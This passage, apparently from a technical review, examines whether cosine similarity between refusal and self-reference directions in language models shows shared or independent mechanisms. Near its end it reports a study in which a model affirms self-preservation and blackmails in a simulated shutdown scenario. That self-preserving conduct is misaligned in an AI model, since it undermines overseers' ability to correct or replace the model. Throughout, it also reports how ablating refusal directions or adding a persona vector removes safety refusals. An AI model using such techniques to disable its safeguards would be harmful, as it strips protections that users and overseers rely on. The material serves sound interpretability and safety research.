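This wider null may be too wide for some directions, because the dimensions with the most variance don't always have the most effect on the model. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, models needed 70% to 90% of their width to keep their prediction error within 5% of normal. In one test, the eight directions with the most variance had about a fifth as much effect on the model as random directions. If refusal and self-reference lie mostly in dimensions with little variance, the correct null is closer to the narrow one. Researchers can check this by measuring how much of each direction's squared length lies along the largest principal components.

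The covariance also has to be calculated after subtracting the average activation. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found that two randomly chosen activations in the middle layers of one image-and-text model had an average cosine of about 0.75, because all activations share a large common component. A difference in means cancels this component, but it dominates the uncentred covariance and makes the effective dimension look smaller than it is.

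### Noise in the estimates

Both nulls ask whether a cosine is too large to be chance. A cosine can also be small because the directions are noisy. A direction from a limited number of prompts is the true difference between the groups plus a noise vector. In a space with many effective dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. They make the measured vectors longer but add almost nothing to the dot product, so the cosine shrinks:

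$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_a R_b} \qquad \text{where} \qquad R = \frac{\lVert\text{true}\rVert^2}{\lVert\text{true}\rVert^2 + \lVert\text{noise}\rVert^2}$$

*R* is the reliability of a direction, and the shrinking of the measured cosine is called attenuation. If the true cosine is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, the measured cosine is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.22. The directions would then appear to be 77° apart when they are 60° apart.

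A little noise in each of thousands of dimensions adds up. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) calculates the total for a refusal direction. With *n* prompts per group and a standard deviation of σ in each of *d* dimensions, the squared length of the noise averages 2*d*σ²/*n*. For 32 prompts per group and 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a length of 16σ, so the two group averages would have to be 16σ apart for the reliability to reach even 0.5. This calculation assumes equal variance in every dimension, but in the same study the formula also predicted the agreement between real directions very closely.

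Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting their data:

1. Divide each group of prompts at random into two halves.
2. Extract the direction separately from each half.
3. Take the cosine *r* between the two results.
4. Convert it to the reliability of the full sample, which is higher because the full sample has twice as many prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula for this is *R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*).
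5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes for brain recordings.

In the example above, the cosine between the two halves' estimates would be about 0.25 for one direction and 0.33 for the other. The formula converts these to reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and dividing 0.22 by √0.2 recovers the true cosine of 0.5.

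If only one of the two vectors is noisy, the correction uses only that vector's reliability. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares noisy brain data with a vision model's output, which has no measurement noise. The brain data had a split-half agreement of 0.578, which gives a reliability of 0.732, so an observed correlation of 0.390 becomes 0.390/√0.732, or 0.456. Comparing a refusal direction with the unembedding vector for "sorry" would work the same way, since the unembedding vector is a fixed part of the model.

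We can check the correction for noise on refusal directions using figures from Joad and colleagues. In Gemma 2 9B, repeated estimates agreed with each other at 0.92 for one refusal contrast and 0.77 for another, and the cosine between the two contrasts averaged 0.10. The correction predicts a cosine of 0.10/√(0.92 × 0.77), or 0.12, without the noise. Averaging the repeated estimates, which removes most of the noise, also gave 0.12.

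Another option is to leave the cosine uncorrected and compare it with the highest value that the noise allows. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two kinds of classification error with the split-half agreement of each, instead of with 1. In the worked example, the highest possible value is √0.2, or about 0.45, so a measured cosine of 0.22 is about half of it. This is safer than correcting the cosine when reliability is very low, because the correction divides by a small and uncertain number and can give a value above 1.

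Attenuation probably doesn't explain Dadfar's low value for the 8B model, at least not attenuation from noise in the self-examination direction. The reported similarities between the activations for "glint" allow a rough estimate of that direction's reliability. If every activation has length 1, the squared distance between the two true averages is 0.96 + 0.97 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.87. Each activation's noise has a squared length of 0.04 or 0.03, and averaging ten independent activations per group reduces the total noise across the two groups to 0.007. The reliability is therefore about 0.99.

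All the self-examinations came from one prompt and all the lake texts from another, so that figure shows only that more texts from those two prompts would give nearly the same direction. Other prompts for self-examination might not. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows how much a direction can change with its source, using emotion directions in a speech model. The researchers built each direction from five of the dataset's ten speakers and compared it with directions from the other five. The cosine between the two "angry" directions was only 0.65, and between "angry" and "surprise" it was 0.60. For "happy", the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. In this model, then, a cosine of 0.60 between two emotions, which would otherwise look like a moderate overlap, was nearly as high as the same emotion could reach with new speakers.

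### Shared comparison groups

The cosines were higher when the same speakers supplied both emotion directions, and by the study's estimate, shared voices accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity. Computing the refusal and self-reference directions against the same neutral prompts has a similar effect. If *h*, *s* and *n* are the average activations for harmful, self-referential and neutral prompts, the two directions are *h* − *n* and *s* − *n*, which both contain −*n*. Anything unusual about the neutral prompts therefore enters both directions with the same sign. For example, if the neutral prompts are all short factual questions, each direction partly represents not being a short factual question.

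The size of the effect depends on how distinctive the neutral prompts are. Suppose the three averages lie in perpendicular directions from a common centre, with the harmful and self-referential averages at a distance of 1 and the neutral average at a distance of *q*. The cosine between the two directions is then

$$\frac{q^2}{1+q^2}$$

This is 0.2 when *q* is 0.5, 0.5 when *q* is 1 (the earlier case of three equally distant groups), and 0.8 when *q* is 2. None of these values reflects a special link between harm and self-reference. But sharing a group doesn't guarantee a high cosine. The two contrasts from Joad and colleagues had a cosine of 0.12 even though both subtracted the same kind of answered harmless prompts.

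Sampling noise in the shared group raises the cosine further. Suppose someone divides a pool of ordinary prompts into three groups at random. The three averages differ only by noise, which has about the same length in each group and points in nearly perpendicular directions. They form an equilateral triangle, so the cosine between the two "concept" directions is about 0.5 even though no concept is involved. In general, if *a* and *b* are the true differences and *v* is the squared length of the noise in each group average, the measured cosine is roughly

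$$\frac{a\cdot b + v}{\sqrt{(\lVert a\rVert^2+2v)(\lVert b\rVert^2+2v)}}$$

If *a* and *b* are perpendicular with length 1 and *v* is 0.25, the measured cosine is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Using separate neutral prompts for each contrast removes *v* from the top of the fraction, so a true cosine of zero would give a measured cosine of about zero. Separate prompts don't remove the effect of *q*, because both sets would still contain the same kind of neutral prompt. A researcher could test for that effect by checking whether the cosine changes with a different kind of neutral prompt, such as requests for stories or code.

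Khindkar and Povarova's control can't settle the matter, because their classifier would place the neutral questions midway between the other two groups for any isosceles triangle, not only the equilateral one described earlier. Put the harmful average at (1, 0), the self-referential average at (−1, 0) and the neutral average at (0, *k*). The neutral average is midway along the line between the other two for every value of *k*, while the cosine between the two directions is

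$$\frac{k^2-1}{k^2+1}$$

With *k* at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the cosine is −0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The midway position therefore shows only that the neutral questions are about equally far from both groups. The cosine depends on how far they are from the line, which the control doesn't measure. The null for random vectors is for two directions that share nothing, but these two share the neutral group, so a cosine 15 standard deviations above that null need not mean that harm and self-reference are related.

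### Which test answers which question

Researchers use at least four tests to decide whether a cosine is meaningful. A cosine can pass one test and fail another because they measure different things.

| Test | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Replaces the self-referential direction with random ones | Is the cosine larger than a direction with no meaning would give? |
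| Label shuffling | Assigns the same prompts to the two groups at random | Do the two groups of prompts differ at all along the refusal direction? |
| Unrelated concepts | Extracts many other directions in the same way | Is self-reference closer to refusal than most concepts are? |
| Bootstrap | Resamples the prompts with replacement and recalculates the cosine | How much could the cosine change with other prompts of the same kind? |

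The result of a random-vector test depends on how the researcher draws the vectors. *SteerCheck* (2026), which proposes checks for steering experiments, draws some from the whole space and some from the span of the eight principal components with the most variance. Cosines between random directions in the same eight dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35. In the whole space of a model with width 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so the eight-dimensional null is more than 20 times as wide.

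Label shuffling keeps the real prompts and activations, so it accounts for uneven variance. *SteerCheck* does this for paired prompts by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, and warns that the shuffled directions may still be aligned with the original. In the extreme case where every pair had the same difference, flipping signs would change only the length and sign of the average. After scaling to length one, every shuffled direction would be the original or its opposite. A real cosine of 0.3 would then produce shuffled cosines of 0.3 and −0.3, so it would never look unusual.

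Comparing average projections onto the refusal direction instead of cosines solves this problem, because it leaves out the scaling. With ten identical pairs, shuffling the labels typically shrinks the average to about a quarter of its original length, so a real effect can be detected. Even then, a positive result is weak evidence about self-reference, because the labels also separate the prompts by topic and tone.

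The best test of whether self-reference has a special relation to refusal is to compare its cosine with refusal to those of unrelated contrasts, such as past versus present tense or cooking versus sport. If all the contrasts, including self-reference, use the same layer, token position, estimator, number of prompts and comparison group, their cosines include the same effects of uneven variance, noise and shared prompts. With 99 other contrasts, self-reference would need the largest absolute cosine of all 100 to be significant at the 1% level. Choosing the contrasts requires judgement, since one about crime, for example, would overlap with refusal for obvious reasons.

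Joad and colleagues' results allow a small version of this comparison in Gemma 2 9B. The cosine between their main safety direction and the direction for "humanizing" requests, the category about the model itself, is 0.234, which is 14 standard deviations from zero on the simplest null. The safety direction's cosines with the three other categories unrelated to safety are 0.127 for incomplete requests, 0.297 for unsupported requests and 0.310 for questions with no definite answer. All four category directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. The humanizing category is in the middle of the range, so its overlap with safety refusals looks ordinary. However, there are only three categories to compare it with, all of them reasons for refusing, so a wider set of concepts might give a different result.

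A bootstrap measures the uncertainty in a cosine but doesn't show whether the cosine exceeds chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives an example from the much larger space of a model's parameters. A single random vector had an average cosine of 2.86 millionths with the gradients from a set of test items, and the 95% interval ran from 1.63 to 4.06 millionths. The interval excludes zero, but the average is only a third of the standard deviation for a single item, so it is well within the range of chance.

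Bootstrap cosines are also too close to zero on average, because resampling adds more noise to directions that are already noisy. If both directions have a reliability of 0.5 and their true cosine is 0.5, the measured cosine is about 0.25 and the resampled cosines centre on about 0.17. Researchers therefore need to correct the interval for this bias. If the two contrasts share a comparison group, researchers should also resample that group once and use the same resample to compute both directions, which preserves the noise they share.

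A claim that two directions are nearly perpendicular needs a confidence interval for their cosine. It isn't enough that the cosine doesn't differ significantly from zero, because a noisy enough measurement would give that result even if the directions overlapped. A stronger approach is to decide in advance which cosines count as negligible, such as those between −0.1 and 0.1, and check whether the whole interval lies inside that range. Khindkar and Povarova give bootstrap intervals for their behavioural results but not for their cosine of 0.252, which is based on ten prompts per group.

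## Does a cosine near zero show that the two mechanisms are independent?

If the whole confidence interval for the cosine between the refusal and self-reference directions lies between −0.1 and 0.1, it is fair to call the directions nearly perpendicular. This does not by itself show that the mechanisms are independent, because perpendicular directions at the layer and token where researchers measured them guarantee nothing about other layers and tokens.

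### What perpendicular directions guarantee

Let *r* and *s* be perpendicular directions of length one, for refusal and self-reference. Steering along *s*, or ablating it, leaves an activation's projection on *r* exactly as it was:

$$r\cdot(x+\alpha s) = r\cdot x \qquad r\cdot\big(x-(s\cdot x)\,s\big) = r\cdot x$$

Both changes involve *r* · *s*, which is zero. The same is true with the roles reversed.

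If the cosine is small but not zero, ablating *s* changes the activation's component along *r* by the cosine times its component along *s*. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the refusal component was 7 for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless prompts, a gap of 5. With Dadfar's cosine of 0.063, ablating a self-examination component of 7 would change the refusal component by 0.44. Steering can have a larger effect because the researcher chooses the length of the added vector. At the same cosine, adding a vector of length 80 would shift the refusal component by 5, the whole gap.

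A claim about mechanisms also concerns the rest of the network and the text the model writes, where perpendicular directions can still be related in at least three ways.

### Three ways to be perpendicular and still related

**Projections can vary together.** Across a set of prompts, the covariance between an activation's projections on two directions *w* and *c* is

$$\text{Cov}(w\cdot x,\; c\cdot x) = w^\top \Sigma\, c$$

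The correlation between the two projections can be far from zero even when *w* · *c* is zero. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier worked example are perpendicular. If the two dimensions are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1, the projections have a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3 and a variance of 5 each, so their correlation is 0.6. Both projections include the first dimension, which varies more, so they tend to rise and fall together.

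Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove a related result for image classifiers. In three or more dimensions, a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept even when the classifier's weights are perpendicular to the concept's vector, because statistical independence and perpendicularity are different properties. For example, a picture's score for "stick" might predict its score for "dog" because sticks often appear in the same pictures as tails and paws.

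A correlation between projections onto the refusal and self-referential directions would depend on the prompts and might disappear with a different test set. It would rule out statistical independence on those prompts, but it wouldn't show that changing one projection changes the other.

**A later layer can read both directions.** Take a two-dimensional example in which refusal is the first axis and self-reference is the second. A neuron in the next layer adds the two components, subtracts 5, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layer then adds this output to the refusal component.

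- For the activation (4, 2), the neuron outputs 1, so the refusal component rises to 5.
- If a researcher first ablates self-reference, the activation is (4, 0). The neuron outputs 0 and the refusal component stays at 4.

The ablation did not change refusal at the layer where it was applied, but it lowered refusal one layer later. If the neuron had a negative weight on the second axis, self-reference would suppress refusal instead. Real layers contain thousands of neurons, and the architecture does not limit each one to a single concept.

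**Normalisation makes every component depend on the others.** RMS normalisation divides each activation by a multiple of its length. The vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so its first component is 0.60 of the length. Adding 12 along the third axis gives (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. The first component is still 3 but is now only 0.23 of the length, so every neuron that takes it as input receives a much weaker signal.

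This can happen even if no neuron reads the third axis. It matters mostly for strong steering, because adding 1 instead of 12 would reduce the share only from 0.60 to 0.59. A large self-referential vector could weaken refusal this way, but so could a random vector of the same length.

### Several directions for one behaviour

Perpendicular directions can control the same behaviour. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages. The adjustment had three goals: adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

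The trained directions had fewer side effects than difference-in-means directions. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the trained direction lowered it to 51.4. Ablating a difference-in-means direction apparently removes more than is necessary to control refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone consists of every weighted sum of a few perpendicular basis vectors in which no weight is negative. With two basis vectors, it is a quarter of a plane. They trained the basis so that any direction in the cone would control refusal, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest sampled directions worked less well as the number of dimensions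 grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps because they have wider residual streams.

Any two basis vectors of such a cone have a cosine of exactly zero and both control refusal, so a cosine of zero does not show that two directions control different behaviours. The direction in the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of the five basis vectors. A self-referential direction that is perpendicular to one refusal direction could also overlap with another that the researcher never extracted. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a Llama and a Qwen model, even five-dimensional subspaces do not fully capture refusal in general contexts, as opposed to safety refusals.

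Joad and colleagues found something similar when they steered three models with directions for 11 categories of refusal. Steering with any of these directions made Gemma 2 9B refuse 92% to 100% of the requests that called for refusal, and 93% to 100% of benign requests. The wording of the refusals still depended on the direction. The humanizing direction made the model stress that it is not human, while several safety directions made it mention harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control for whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses.

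The results for Gemma are so close to 100% that they could hide real differences in strength between directions. In the other two models, the direction for incomplete requests was clearly weaker. It led Llama 3 8B to refuse 65% of the requests that warranted refusal and Qwen 7B to refuse 50%, whereas most other directions produced refusal rates over 90%.

The directions also differed much more in their effects under ablation than under steering. On a pooled test set, Joad and colleagues measured the share of harmful-prompt refusals that disappeared when they ablated each direction. In Qwen, this share ranged from 0.9% for the direction from unsupported requests to 73.5% for the direction from wrongly refused harmless prompts. In Gemma, no single category's direction removed more than 14.1%, but a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81.1%. Ablating Gemma's main safety direction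 removed only 1.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that ablating a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. The two results come from different test sets, which may explain some of the difference.

A shared component could explain why steering and ablation give such different results. Suppose two refusal directions each contain the same core *c*, plus a part of their own that is three times as long:

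$$d_1 = c + 3t_1 \qquad d_2 = c + 3t_2$$

Two vectors can have a cosine near zero and still trigger refusal through a shared component. Suppose *d*₁ = *c* + 3*t*₁ and *d*₂ = *c* + 3*t*₂, where *c*, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and adding *c* can trigger refusal. The cosine between *d*₁ and *d*₂ is then 0.1. Adding either vector to an activation adds all of *c*, so both can trigger refusal. But ablating *d*₁ leaves 90% of the squared length of *c*, so the model may still refuse.

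Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to the refusal categories and a larger number specific to one or a few, which supports this account. The example also applies to self-reference. If the self-referential direction contained the same core, its cosine with the refusal direction could be 0.1 even though steering along either one would activate a shared component.

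### Representational independence

The cones did not show whether perpendicular refusal directions work separately inside the model. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and recorded, at every layer, the cosine between the last token's activation and each of the two directions. They then repeated the runs while ablating one direction and recorded the cosine with the other.

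In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. The neuron in the two-dimensional example produces the same kind of effect. Ablation also shortens the activation, but this cannot explain the weakening. Removing a component raises the activation's cosine with any direction perpendicular to that component that the activation already points towards, and the measured cosines fell.

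Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions *λ* and *μ* satisfy it if, at every layer *l* under consideration,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big)$$

Here *x*⁽ˡ⁾ is the normal activation, and the subscript "abl" marks the activation after ablating the named direction throughout the network. Removing one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other. Because the comparison covers later layers, it includes the effects of neurons, attention and normalisation.

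Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions that meet the condition by adding a training penalty for any change in these cosines. In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting direction and the difference-in-means direction barely affected each other. The researchers then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of all earlier ones. In each model, they found several directions that affected refusal significantly more than random vectors did, although later directions had weaker effects.

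Ablating several of these directions together also affected refusal more than ablating one, but combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. This suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal, because removing a second version of the same signal should have added little.

Exact equality is almost impossible, because ablation shortens any activation that has a component along the removed direction. In the vector (3, 4, 12), removing the third component raises the cosine with the first axis from 0.23 to 0.60, although the first component is unchanged. If the removed component accounts for only 4% of the squared length, the other cosines rise by only about 2%. Researchers therefore must decide how much change to tolerate, just as they must decide which cosines count as negligible.

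Wollschläger and colleagues measured independence only at the last token and on harmful instructions. A comparison with self-reference would need prompts about the model too, since a link might appear only when the model describes itself. The researchers also acknowledge training all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

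Two directions can affect the same behaviour even if they are perfectly representationally independent. The refusal directions that passed the test all influence refusal. If the neuron's output in the two-dimensional example went straight to the next-token prediction instead of the refusal axis, ablating self-reference would leave the refusal component at 4 in every layer but still change whether the model refused. Showing that steering self-reference does not weaken a safeguard therefore requires measuring refusals directly.

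### A persona direction that suppresses refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a workshop paper, reports a small cosine alongside a large change in behaviour. It compares the refusal direction with a "compliant persona" direction, obtained by contrasting system prompts that asked the model to be compliant with prompts that asked for the opposite. The cosine between the two directions was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Cosines with a random direction were all below 0.045 in absolute value.

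Only 3% of one vector's squared length lay along the other in Llama, and 8% in Qwen, even though compliance and refusal are close to opposites in meaning, which might suggest a cosine near −1. The researchers added the persona direction while the models answered 313 harmful prompts. They then tested whether removing that direction, or a random one, would restore refusal.

| Intervention | Refusal rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal rate, Qwen 2.5 7B |
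|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added and removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then a random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery to 96.8% is almost guaranteed, because removing the persona direction at the layer where the researchers had just added it deletes everything they added. The result mainly shows that Llama can refuse without the small persona component that its activations normally contain.

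The 85.9% in the next row is better evidence. There, the persona direction was removed after two layers had already processed the added vector and could have spread its effect to other directions. The removal still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. Much of the effect on refusal must therefore have depended on the persona direction still being present at that point.

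The refusal rate alone exaggerates how compliant Llama became. Of the steered replies, 42.2% bypassed refusal and 56.2% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or otherwise broken. The intervention disrupted the model as well as changing its character. Adding a random vector of the same length would have shown how much disruption, including the effect of normalisation, contributed to the fall in refusals, but none of the 11 conditions in the main safety test did this.

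A long enough vector can cancel refusal even at a small negative cosine. At −0.18, a persona vector of length 28 would close a gap of 5 between refused and answered requests. The paper argues that the added vector did not simply cancel refusal because the cosine was far from −1, but the cosine alone does not establish this.

The researchers have another argument for a later interaction. Adding the refusal direction early in Llama left the refusal rate at 2.6%, but adding it at one later layer raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at two later layers raised the rate to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes refusal and that the persona prevents it from reaching the output. But the early addition also caused other problems, as they acknowledge, so its failure to restore refusal is hard to interpret.

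Results from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters are enough to show that a modest cosine can accompany a strong behavioural link. They are weaker evidence about introspective self-reference, because the persona contrast concerns how obedient the model is.

### Self-reports that change when refusal is removed

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests a link in the other direction, from refusal to what a model reports about itself. The researchers added a vector for one of 500 concepts, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that they might have done so and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A second language model judged the answers.

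Ablating the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%. The rate at which the model both detected the concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms, in which the model reported a concept that nobody had planted, rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates therefore grew from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points, which a general tendency to agree can't explain.

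This was hard to see from the geometry. The researchers compared concepts that the model usually detected with concepts it usually missed. The difference between the two groups lay almost entirely along the largest principal component of the concept vectors, with a cosine of 0.97. That component's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.09.

This is partly because detection does not depend on one direction. When the researchers replaced the component of detected concepts along the main direction with that of a missed concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. A cosine with the main direction therefore leaves out about half of the relevant signal.

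Detection is also partly nonlinear. For 23.3% of the pairs of detectable concepts, the model reported an injected thought both when the researchers added the difference between the two concept vectors and when they added its opposite. If detection depended on the projection onto a single direction, at most one of these additions should have triggered a report. A cosine measures the angle between two vectors, so it can't represent a mechanism that responds to a large change in either direction.

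The study traces this response to "gate" features in later layers, which make the answer "No" more likely unless earlier features suppress them. The most important gate showed the same pattern of activity after the researchers ablated refusal, so they describe the circuit as developing independently of refusal. They suggest that removing refusal may let the model use sources of evidence that the original model does not use.

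A circuit for detecting changes can therefore be largely separate from refusal while the model's reports still depend heavily on refusal. The researchers suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts, which would affect whether it reports what it has detected even if detection is unchanged. These results come mostly from one model and an artificial task, although ablation also improved detection in four other models. The main detection direction is also not self-referential in the usual sense, since it comes from comparing concepts such as "bread" rather than text about the model.

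*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 study, reports a similar increase for another kind of self-report in the same model. Answers that affirmed self-preservation rose from 11.4% to 61.4% after refusal ablation. Suppressing the assistant axis produced a similar shift, which the study attributes to an "orthogonal mechanism". If both results hold, two separate directions can suppress the same kind of answer, just as several perpendicular directions can produce refusal.

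The study also found a direction, derived from responses to Zen koans, that reduced blackmail in a simulated shutdown scenario by 46 percentage points. It reports that this direction is structurally separate from the self-preservation direction, and that the reduction involved neither self-preservation nor refusal. So what a model says about wanting to continue and what it does when threatened with replacement may depend on different directions. The angle between refusal and "self-preservation" could differ depending on whether the researcher used the direction for what the model says or the one for what it does.

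A rise in affirming answers is also harder to interpret than a rise in correct detections, because researchers can check whether a concept was present in the activations but have no comparable way to check whether a model wants to preserve itself. Refusal ablation might reveal a suppressed answer, or it might make the model more willing to go along with the question. Asking equally leading questions with plainly false premises would help distinguish these two explanations.

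### When perpendicularity is good evidence

A small cosine is still useful. It means that intervening on one direction has little direct effect on the other, and in some settings that direct effect predicts behaviour well. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how the vector affected resistance to harmful prompts under one type of attack in five of six models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

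A low cosine is most persuasive alongside interventions on both directions. Psychologists use a similar argument, called a double dissociation, when one brain injury impairs speech but not memory and another impairs memory but not speech. For refusal and self-reference, researchers would need four results:

- Changing the refusal direction changes refusal.
- Changing the refusal direction leaves self-reports alone.
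- Changing the self-referential direction changes self-reports.
- Changing the self-referential direction leaves refusal alone.

Researchers need to ablate each direction separately because one mechanism can affect the other without being affected by it. Suppose refusal and self-report are perpendicular axes, and a later layer subtracts half of the refusal component from the self-report component. An activation with a refusal component of 4 and a self-report component of 3 becomes (4, 1). Ablating self-report leaves refusal at 4, so a researcher who tried only this might conclude that the two mechanisms are independent. But ablating refusal raises the final self-report component from 1 to 3. The cosine between the two directions is zero throughout, so it can't show whether one mechanism affects the other.

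Current evidence is compatible with such an asymmetry. Dadfar steered self-examination and saw no loss of refusal, though on only three harmful prompts. The detection and self-preservation studies tested the opposite direction, and both found that ablating refusal greatly changed self-reports. The three studies can't establish a one-way influence because they used different models and different kinds of self-report. But Dadfar's test would have missed any influence of refusal on self-examination, however many harmful prompts it had included, because it steered only self-examination.

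Khindkar and Povarova came closest to a double dissociation by selectively weakening either kind of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. At a later layer, however, removing harm-related features also affected the model's replies about itself. The cosine there was 0.252, so mechanisms can be partly separable even when their directions are not close to perpendicular.

A convincing version of this test would include random directions of matched strength, enough prompts to detect a small loss of refusal, and measurements at several layers. It would also need more than one intervention strength, since a weak intervention may have no visible effect and a very strong one may disrupt the model's behavior in general. Ablation can also miss a real dependence if backup features maintain refusal after the direction is removed. Joad and colleagues point to earlier work on such "hydra" features, which stay dormant until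 someone suppresses the features that normally produce refusal.

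## Does a large cosine show a shared mechanism?

The largest reported cosine between refusal and a self-referential direction is 0.39, in Gemma 2 2B. Directions for two kinds of refusal have cosines of up to 0.79 with each other. Chance probably doesn't explain a value that high, even if there are few effective dimensions. But the two directions may share something other than a mechanism, such as a dimension that is large in every activation, or a phrase like "as an AI" that appears in both kinds of reply.

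### Why unrelated activations look alike

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared randomly chosen words from different sentences in three early language models. In GPT-2, their average cosine was about 0.6 in most middle layers and almost 1 in the last. These averages are high because of anisotropy, the uneven spread of activations across dimensions. If random words averaged 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 would be less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average for random pairs from the similarities measured in that layer.

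A single large coordinate is enough to produce this effect. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) both have length 5, and their cosine is 0. If both acquire a third coordinate of 12, their lengths become 13 and their cosine becomes

$$\frac{3\times4 + 4\times(-3) + 12\times12}{13\times13} = \frac{144}{169} \approx 0.85$$

Removing the third coordinate brings the cosine back to 0. With a third coordinate of 50, ten times the original length, the cosine would be 0.99.

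Real models contain such coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so in *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) could calculate how much each dimension contributed in four models with 768 dimensions each. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension supplied about 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed the top dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones, so the removal largely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar.

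Timkey and van Schijndel also set each dimension to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions. The dimensions that contributed most to the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. A high cosine can therefore come largely from dimensions with little influence on a model's predictions. They recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

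The problem persists in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random activations in the base versions of Qwen3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports 0.98 between unrelated questions in a larger Qwen3 model. But *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between activations for different prompts of only about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, compared with about 0.8 in a Pythia model.

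### What subtraction removes

Refusal and self-referential directions are usually differences between averages. The subtraction cancels any constant coordinate, which removes most of this inflation. Subtracting one overall average from every vector has a similar effect. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), doing so reduced the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters in a small Pythia model from 0.362 to 0.002.

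However, subtraction cancels only what stays constant between a group and its comparison group. Suppose the harmful and self-referential averages are (3, 4, 12) and (4, −3, 12), as in the first example, and both comparison groups average (0, 0, 2). The directions are then (3, 4, 10) and (4, −3, 10), and their cosine is 0.80.

This distinction matters in two of the models that Holmström and colleagues studied. In OPT 6.7B, an older model, random activations had an average cosine of 0.99, but it took 3,477 principal components to account for 98% of the variance. Most of the similarity came from a constant offset, which subtraction cancels. In Qwen3 8B, two components accounted for 98% of the variance. Any two contrasts whose two sides differ even slightly along those axes could have a high cosine, positive or negative.

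Some of the largest values are "massive activations", which can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced them in Qwen3 4B to a single early layer, where the first token's vector suddenly grows. The vector then keeps nearly the same direction in later layers, whatever the input. Extreme activations vary greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B.

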